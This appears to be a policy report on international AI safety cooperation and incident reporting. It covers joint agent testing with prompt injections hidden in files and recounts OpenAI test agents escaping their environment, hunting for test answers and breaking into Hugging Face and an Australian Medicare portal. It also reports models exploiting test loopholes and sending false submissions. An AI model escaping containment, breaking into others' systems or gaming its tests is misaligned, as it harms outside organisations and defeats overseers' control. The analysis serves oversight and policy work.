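At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a move towards rigorous, comparable measurement of AI capabilities and risks. CAISI, the American member, hosted the meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would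 continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

A network that focuses on measurement is easier to sustain, because governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to test it. But test results protect people only if someone acts on them, and the members have not publicly committed to warn each other of attacks or to restrict dangerous models.

Much of the practical work consists of joint exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests and share the analysis. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an early exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested AI agents. The network released the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office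 contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, though the testers used CAISI's code for one set of tasks. Singapore led a study of fraud and leaked information in nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. The larger of two models behaved safely in 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, and the smaller model in 24% and 21%, respectively.

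The Canadian team found that the smaller model resisted some attacks better in Farsi than in English. But the agents often began the harmful task and then failed to finish it, so the team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. A group of English-speaking allies could easily have missed this.

### Why two laboratories can get different scores

Britain led the cyber part of the exercise. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles: Intercode, with 79 puzzles, and Cybench, with 40 of professional difficulty. Agents built on the models had ten attempts at each puzzle, which they solved by finding a hidden string of text. The main purpose was to learn which testing choices change the results, so that institutes could later compare their findings.

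The choice of puzzles affected the results most. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Two laboratories using different puzzles could therefore both measure the same model correctly and still disagree about whether it is a capable hacker.

Other choices mattered less, or affected only one model. When the testers raised the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried about 2.4 times as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive. (The list of key findings swaps the two models here, apparently by mistake.) Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop brought almost no improvement, but Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide what a stronger model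 can do. When the testers removed a tool, the agents usually worked around this, for example by running Python from the command line, so taking away tools may not reliably contain an agent.

Faults in the test may have distorted the comparison. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the Intercode records found signs of a technical fault in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. If all of those attempts had succeeded without the fault, Model F's score would rise from 56.5% to about 74% and Model E's from 67.5% to about 72%, putting Model F ahead. The true effect was probably much smaller, since the agents could still have solved these puzzles another way, but an institute would need to read the records to know how much smaller.

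Laboratories can also count success differently, either by averaging a model's attempts or by checking whether any attempt succeeded. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An average score suits a company that wants an agent to work reliably, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), addresses part of this problem. It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts when they want to know the most a model can do, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about its limits. This is sensible, but it means two careful laboratories may still publish different numbers, because one measured typical performance and the other tried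 to measure the maximum.

The guide came out in July 2026, three months after Mythos, and leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications. AISI's simulated company network is one such test of agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give particular attention to agents next.

Secrecy makes comparison even harder. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold dangerous material such as cyber test sets. Attackers could learn from published tests, and developers could train their models on the answers. But other laboratories cannot repeat an evaluation without the tests. A small group has an advantage here because its members could privately share material they would not publish.

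### What scientists could agree on

Governments outside the network need another way to learn what the tests mean, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The report reviews the evidence and grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed, including Jessica Newman, who wrote the Berkeley report of 2019. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the published list includes China but not the United States.

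On cyber risk, they found more evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. This evidence came from AI companies' own security analyses, so outsiders could not fully check it, as with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. They also found that testing models before release had become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

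Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations, which probably helps so many governments support the report but leaves each to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. The report appeared in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so part of it was soon out of date.

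A better-timed meeting in Singapore in May drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome in July as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Contributors came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a "broad expectation" among scientists that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will spread, partly through open models with weak safeguards, "causing cybersecurity disruptions within months". It puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

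The first half of this forecast has held up fairly well, as the tests of the open Chinese model Kimi K3 showed. The second half is harder to judge, because October's wave of disclosed flaws may have come from defenders' own searches. The forecast was also vague, since the contributors did not define a disruption or say how likely one was.

Agreement between American and Chinese experts is useful because neither government can easily dismiss it as the other side's propaganda. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, argues that rivals can share some safety research while giving up little, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Its priorities for cyber risk include harder tests, faster patching, ways to detect groups of agents working together, and shared reporting of serious incidents. Methods for writing patches will be easier to share because they help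 everyone, whereas a military can also use harder tests of hacking ability to find out which model makes the best weapon.

### Three circles of cooperation

In December 2024, Philip Zelikow, former Google head Eric Schmidt and two co-authors proposed a way to organise this cooperation in a paper for the Hoover Institution, an American research institute. They wanted the United States and its allies to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models, and for the possibility of a model escaping human control.

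They arranged cooperation in three circles. The innermost is a defence coalition of countries that are "ready, willing, and able". The second covers AI producers, their suppliers, and a wider community of AI institutes. The outermost serves the rest of the world.

Members of the small inner circle would assess threats, develop countermeasures and prepare their societies for attacks. The case for keeping the circle small is that some of this work requires classified information, which defenders might need to combine with a company's most valuable models, and no government would do that in front of 192 others. Zelikow and colleagues also wanted governments to be able to test models themselves, because companies "should not grade their own homework". The wider circles could start with voluntary guidance, which might later become international norms and formal technical standards.

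By 2026 the Five Eyes roughly matched the first circle, the network of institutes matched part of the second, and the UN's directory of cyber contacts matched a small part of the third. But nobody had connected them. The Five Eyes statement sets out no procedure for passing a warning to the network or to the UN's contacts, and a hospital in Ghana would have to find it online.

The second circle is also the hardest to complete. Zelikow and colleagues had warned that the best open model in the world might already be Chinese. A circle of producers without Chinese companies would have had no say over the release of Kimi K3, and the least careful party limits how much protection any agreement on precautions can provide. Including Chinese companies would mean sharing less, because the American members would fear helping a rival.

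### Speed against reach

The best size for a group of allies that shares warnings depends partly on how fast an attack spreads. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw and each day break into a fixed share of the remaining vulnerable machines. A country that receives a warning can immediately protect all of its machines that attackers haven't yet broken into. Five allies with 40% of the world's vulnerable machines can agree on a warning in one day. A group of fifty countries that includes those five has 90% of the machines but needs ten days.

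| Who gets the warning | Machines saved if attackers take 5% a day | Machines saved if attackers take 20% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Five allies only, on day 1 | 38% | 32% |
| All fifty countries, on day 10 | 54% | 10% |
| Five allies on day 1, the others on day 10 | 68% | 37% |

The larger group does better against the slow attack and much worse against the fast one. Warning the allies first and the others later works best in both cases, so governments can have both speed and reach if the small group passes its warnings on. No warning would arrive in time against an attack as fast as NotPetya.

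Allies have reasons to keep a warning to themselves. Describing a flaw that has no patch also shows attackers how to exploit it, and an intelligence agency may want to use the flaw. The allies can reduce the risk of helping attackers by sharing the technical details only with each other and telling everyone else only which product to disconnect or patch. It is harder to stop them from withholding a warning for intelligence use, because other countries would not know that the allies had kept anything back.

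Allies can also hurt themselves by withholding warnings from other countries. NotPetya harmed American companies but began in Ukraine, which belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the network of institutes, so a warning shared only within those groups would not have reached it.

AI abilities can also spread outside the alliance. In September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities without a copy of the original. If the accusation is right, a promise by the allies to guard their models' files would not be enough to keep those abilities within the alliance.

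Trust within the group has limits too, as the American order showed. But close partners can achieve a lot without waiting for a larger group. For example, Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, a model anyone could download, and the results served as a warning to countries that had no part in the test.

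## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: accidental attacks and late notice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, stopped it and warned the public before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but Australia did not hear about it until September. Australia belongs to both the Five Eyes and the network of AI institutes, but such memberships are little help when the company responsible has not noticed the break-in.

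Neither break-in did much damage, but they are the best available evidence of how long an AI accident can stay hidden and who finds out first.

### The victim published first

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They escaped their test environment and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and by 13 July the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network.

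Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Its staff linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company admitted its role the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the staff discovered the link almost by chance, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel certain credentials and heard that it had already done so. The voluntary UN norms expect a victim to notify the country where an attack began, but Hugging Face could not have known which country that was.

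OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one team saw agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the wider problem, and the tests resumed.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. The analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That week includes the attack but not the warning in May or the days in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of why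 notice came late.

The attack was almost certainly an accident. The agents were looking for test answers, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had reasonably assumed it was dealing with a hostile attacker. A government that found the same agents in a military network would probably have assumed the same.

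When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. Developers could, with very little effort, approve emergency responders for such programmes before an attack.

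### An email to a public inbox

The Australian case began before dawn on 19 June (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it read internal files and aggregate figures and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

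Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
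| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| First reading to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | about 4 days |
| Email to telling the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The email reached Australia 83 days after the break-in, or 84 if counted from the American date of 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it had needed the time between discovery and notice to validate and investigate the facts.

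That explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI went public about Hugging Face one day after connecting its agents to the attack, while it was still investigating. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, which may explain why OpenAI disclosed it sooner. But Hugging Face had also already announced the break-in, whereas nobody in Australia seems to have known about the one at Medicare.

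Laws on reporting breaches usually allow much less time. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation gave organisations 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell a regulator. On that schedule, OpenAI's notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it arrived. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. Under that deadline, the notice would have been due by 27 August.

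Neither law clearly fits the case. The agent apparently took no personal data, and the European duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, not on whoever broke in. California's definition of a critical incident focuses on injury, death and catastrophic risk. Even if California's law had applied, the report would have gone to officials in that state.

A stricter deadline also wouldn't have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because the deadline would have run only from discovery. OpenAI found the break-in only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search the records of billions of agent runs. A deadline that starts at discovery may even discourage companies from searching thoroughly. Developers would also need a duty to monitor their agents, at least when the agents can reach the internet.

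Detecting the Medicare break-in earlier might also have helped Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it within three days, the company would have had almost three weeks to tighten its tests before 11 July, though it may not have used that time to do so, given the other warnings it missed.

The Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by emailing an inbox where the public can report flaws. This is a normal way to report a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already used this one. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day. Its technical staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline within a few days, but they were slower to tell the rest of the government. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September, when someone in the minister's office asked whether the institute had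 been involved.

### Accidents at other companies

In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It disclosed six further incidents in September.

Other developers then searched their own records. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that similar incidents soon came to light at other firms, which had not previously discovered or disclosed them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

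In October Anthropic reported stranger cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and in early October told the police, who also complained about the delay. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa case involved neither a hacked model nor a conventional intrusion, so ordinary rules on cyberattacks might well overlook it.

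All of these incidents affected live systems that belonged to other people. In the laboratory, by contrast, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm now looks feasible, but this does not mean that anyone has released one. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of how often they happen, because a company that searches its records more carefully will find more.

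People disagree about what went wrong. IAPS calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and the first known case in which an AI system chose a target and carried out an entire attack that its developer did not intend. The Medicare break-in came earlier but was not yet public. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments and thinks that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented the failures. His explanation fits Hugging Face better than Medicare, where the agent was doing research on the internet. This dispute matters more for prevention than for reporting, and Thallam himself suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

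### What a useful notice would contain

In October the American government began to define what companies should report. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It covers events in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses, which created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not lead to one.

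This definition was written with the developer's controls in mind, and it doesn't clearly cover the Medicare case. The agent got around blocks that belonged to Services Australia, so OpenAI could argue that none of its own limits had failed. The guidance also excludes events caused mainly by a hostile instruction, such as a prompt injection. That distinction is useful to researchers, but a hospital needs a warning whether or not somebody tricked the agent in its network.

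A simpler and better trigger for notices between companies and states would be that an agent has entered or changed a system without its owner's permission. Near-misses need a different procedure because there could be so many. If one run in a million produced a near-miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000. Companies could report these in batches to a national AI institute and save urgent notices for break-ins.

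The urgent notice should go to the owner of the affected system and to the cyber security agency in the owner's country. The American guidance names only American recipients, so following it alone would not have got a warning to Canberra. A foreign government may also dislike the NSA learning about an unpatched flaw in its systems first, given what happened with EternalBlue. Companies therefore need a current list of foreign contacts, or a government that reliably passes their warnings on.

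Speed and accuracy conflict less if the report comes in two parts. Within 24 hours of finding good evidence of a break-in, the company could say which system its agent had entered, when, and whether the agent might still have access. A full account could follow later in the investigation. Hugging Face published its disclosure before it knew the source of the attack or had finished checking whether customers' data was affected, but readers could still act on its advice to replace their access tokens.

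OpenAI's public targets are looser. It promised to disclose incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation, but the company decides when an incident is ready.

The content of OpenAI's email to Australia was fairly good. OpenAI explained how the agent got in, what it read and what it left behind, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A standard form could add the technical traces the owner should look for in its logs, a named person to call at any hour, and how sure the company is of each claim. The first line should say plainly that an AI agent has broken in.

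Some of this information is dangerous to publish, so any unpatched flaw should go through coordinated disclosure. The victim may also want secrecy for weaker reasons. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the break-in without mutual agreement. A fixed date for a public summary would stop either side from delaying it indefinitely.

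Companies also fear that an honest report could expose them to legal action. Hoefer notes that a description of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help other developers. Australia's taskforce was considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

A company can have a selfish reason to hide an incident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting one does the company 10 units of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would do it 30 units of harm. Silence then does 6 units of harm on average, so a selfish company keeps quiet. Reporting becomes the better choice for the company if the harm from being caught rises above 50, or if legal protection reduces the harm from reporting below 6. Complete immunity would be unfair to the victims. A more reasonable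 rule would count prompt notice in the company's favour and punish concealment heavily.

### Plans that stop at prevention

Even prompt notice is of limited use if its recipients don't know what to do next. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and include little about responding to them together. The policies do set internal thresholds at which a company must add safeguards or stop. But Mengesha expects that in a crisis, companies and governments will hold the most important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

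He blames the same collective-action problem that discourages other precautions. Vague plans also leave a company freer to bargain with regulators and competitors. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players invested much less in preventing a disaster when they did not know where the danger threshold was, even though they wanted to cooperate.

Mengesha proposes a public register of "if-then" plans. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what they would do, what would make them act and what resources they had set aside. The register's staff would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and could keep them confidential so that attackers would not learn from them.

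The attack on Hugging Face shows how such plans might work together. Suppose Hugging Face had promised to send the technical traces of any unidentified AI intruder to every large developer within a day, and the developers had promised to search their logs within another day. If Hugging Face had sent the traces on 14 July, OpenAI might have recognised its agents on 15 July, four days before its own alarm. The agents were still attacking OpenAI's network then, and gained full control of one of its research clusters only on 19 July.

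Mengesha points to international health rules, which require countries to report certain signs of disease within a set time, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents, which are meant to prevent arguments about terms in an emergency. AI incidents are harder to categorize, but a shared vocabulary would still have helped Services Australia, whose staff had to decide whether they were dealing with a flaw or an attack.

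A register could easily fill up with promises that nobody intends to keep. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests that companies put up money and lose it if they fail to act when their own conditions are met. This might work for a promise to call within 24 hours, but it would work less well for a promise to respond to "serious" signs of danger, because the company and the register's staff could argue for months about whether the signs were serious. Regular drills would test the plans at lower cost and reveal outdated phone numbers.

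The American government's own arrangements have a similar gap. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes the June dispute over Anthropic's models as a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went. She proposes a centre where the government and AI companies would share information about threats. That could help an American company learn what intelligence agencies know, but a foreign victim would still depend on someone passing on the warning.

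### Can competitors share their accidents?

AI companies worry that working together on safety could break competition law, which limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of legal action can deter them even when the fear has little basis. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. Until that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had a joint position recognising the benefits of some cooperation between competitors.

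Sharing information about incidents and near-misses is one kind of cooperation Felstead would like to encourage. Some of this sharing already happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, although few details are public.

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies share or agree to do. Agreeing to pause development together after an accident would restrict what they sell, which is a central concern of competition law. Sharing a list of the traces an agent left behind carries less risk, because it reveals nothing about prices or product plans. Reports of near-misses fall between the two, because a detailed account might show a competitor how a company trains its next model. The companies could instead send the details to a public body, which would remove the commercial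 information before passing the lesson on to the others.

Competition law does not justify notifying a victim late. Services Australia does not compete with OpenAI, and telling an organisation that an agent has broken into its systems involves no agreement. Felstead's proposals for clearer legal guidance would help most with shared tests and joint pauses, where companies have better reason to worry about competition law.

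### When developers help write the rules

OpenAI's plan of April 2026 called for a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share information about threats and respond together, according to TechInformed. This was before OpenAI's own agents caused any trouble, and the company was thinking mainly of criminals and other malicious users. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, warned that even mid-tier models could give such groups a real advantage, as reported in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Such a hub could have carried Hugging Face's question to OpenAI in July, even though the attacking agents belonged to one of the hub's likely members.

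On 21 October OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which argues that governments should require model developers, hosting services, businesses that build on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. It cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. It also calls for public institutions to test models before release and for common rules on what developers must disclose.

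OpenAI's call for binding duties deserves attention because the company knows more about the attack than anyone else and the duties would apply to it too. But OpenAI also benefits from describing an accident at one company as a weakness of the whole industry, because this shifts part of the responsibility to hosts and users. Hugging Face was responsible for fixing the flaws in its software, but that does not make it equally responsible for an attack by another company's agents. Common rules may also suit a large developer with many lawyers better than a small one.

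The same difficulty affects an open letter on cyber defence. OpenAI published it and more than 100 companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*. In the letter, OpenAI first asks every organisation to raise its security standards. This is sound advice, but many of the signatories sell the products that organisations would buy to follow it. Jake Williams of the research firm IANS saw a "very real conflict of interest" in a joint warning that AI companies helped write, according to CPO Magazine.

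One way to judge a developer's proposal is by whether it would have forced the developer to act differently in its own worst case. A duty to monitor test agents would have forced OpenAI to act differently in June, and a 72-hour deadline would have done so in August. Money for hospitals to improve their defences would not have, although it may be worth spending for other reasons. Governments can accept both kinds of proposal, but they should not accept money for defences as a substitute for rules that change what developers do.

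They also need a way to check what companies tell them. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood could examine, and a public investigator with access to the logs could have asked about May and August too. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to be independent of developers and to cover open models and the many agents that other businesses build. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. When an agent runs on an open model, the model's developer may never see what it does, so the law would have to require the agent's operator to report incidents. Many operators will be small businesses that don't know about this requirement, and some will be criminals who ignore it.

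## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, a standing line through which each government can warn the other of a serious event involving AI. Companies in the two countries make the world's most powerful models. Each government accuses the other of breaking into its networks, so either would find it much harder to believe a warning from the other like the one OpenAI emailed to Australia.

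### One agreement with two names

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May. Within days, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The idea of a warning system became public on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

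Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Washington expected the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing expected it "in" November.

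The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list leaves this out and uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, since the White House uses its term for AI in general. But superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing warning could claim that the term did not cover an ordinary AI agent.

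Neither list contains minimum safeguards for AI models or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel but could matter as much if soldiers were the first to find an AI agent in one of their networks.

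### Friendly words and new chip controls

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences. He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

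Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against its security risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

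Bessent reported the most definite result the next day, when he told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version leaves much more room for cyber operations, because a state could argue that an agent that enters a rival's power grid and waits there has not carried out a major military action. The people behind GTG-1002 might have complied with both versions, since they approved the main steps themselves.

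Bessent's account is the only evidence for this agreement, so it is unclear whether China understands it the same way. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is not publicly known whether the channel is in use.

### How a warning would travel

The two governments first have to agree on which incidents should trigger a message, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

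Triolo's trigger would have covered the Medicare break-in, while Chan's would probably not have covered that or the attack on Hugging Face. Chan's higher threshold would keep minor alerts out of the channel, but the harm may already have happened by the time a message arrives. The governments could use both thresholds by letting technical staff exchange routine notices of break-ins and reserving urgent messages for incidents affecting critical infrastructure. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks the leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

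A government can only send a warning if it knows about the incident. Triolo therefore thinks both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. He expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The officials in charge so far, Bessent and He Lifeng, handle economic policy and would need a quick way to reach the people who run power grids and armies.

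Even good reporting rules would miss attacks that use open models. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack an American water company, the Chinese government might have nothing to report.

The recipient also has to know that a message is real. A convincing fake could be worse than no warning, because it might persuade engineers to disconnect a healthy grid. AI can now imitate voices, so a digital signature is better proof than a voice on the phone. Conficker's author used digital signatures to keep others from taking over the Conficker botnet. Each government would sign its messages with a secret key, and the other would check them with a matching public key that officials had exchanged in person. The recipient could then confirm an urgent message by calling a named official on a separate line.

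The signature proves who sent the message but not that its contents are true, so the message should give the recipient facts to check. It could contain the same details as a company's notice to a victim, plus a full list of the accounts and machines the agent used and a description of what the developer has done to stop the agent. If the two governments agree beforehand on a form and on translations of the technical terms, their staff will not have to argue about wording during an incident.

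### An hour's warning for a power grid

Suppose an AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it, and uses a stolen password to enter the office network of a power company in a Chinese province. The agent looks for a route to the equipment that controls the grid and installs a program that will continue the search on its own.

| Minutes after the break-in | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the office network |
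| 20 | The American company notices |
| 30 | It stops the agent and alerts the US government |
| 60 | A warning reaches Beijing |
| 90 | The power company has cancelled the password and cut the link between its offices and its control room |

Whether the warning prevents a blackout depends on how fast the program works. If it is equally likely to reach the control equipment at any time in the first six hours, the power company acts in time in 75% of cases. If the program always gets there within two hours, the company acts in time in only 25%. Evidence on speed is mixed. NotPetya crippled Maersk within minutes, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to break into AISI's hardened test network, which had no staff to respond to an alarm.

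The warning could also help even if it came too late to prevent a blackout. Engineers who know that an intruder has reached the control system can stop trusting their screens and operate equipment by hand. Hospitals can check their generators and postpone surgeries. Neighbouring provinces can check their own networks for the same stolen password or malicious program.

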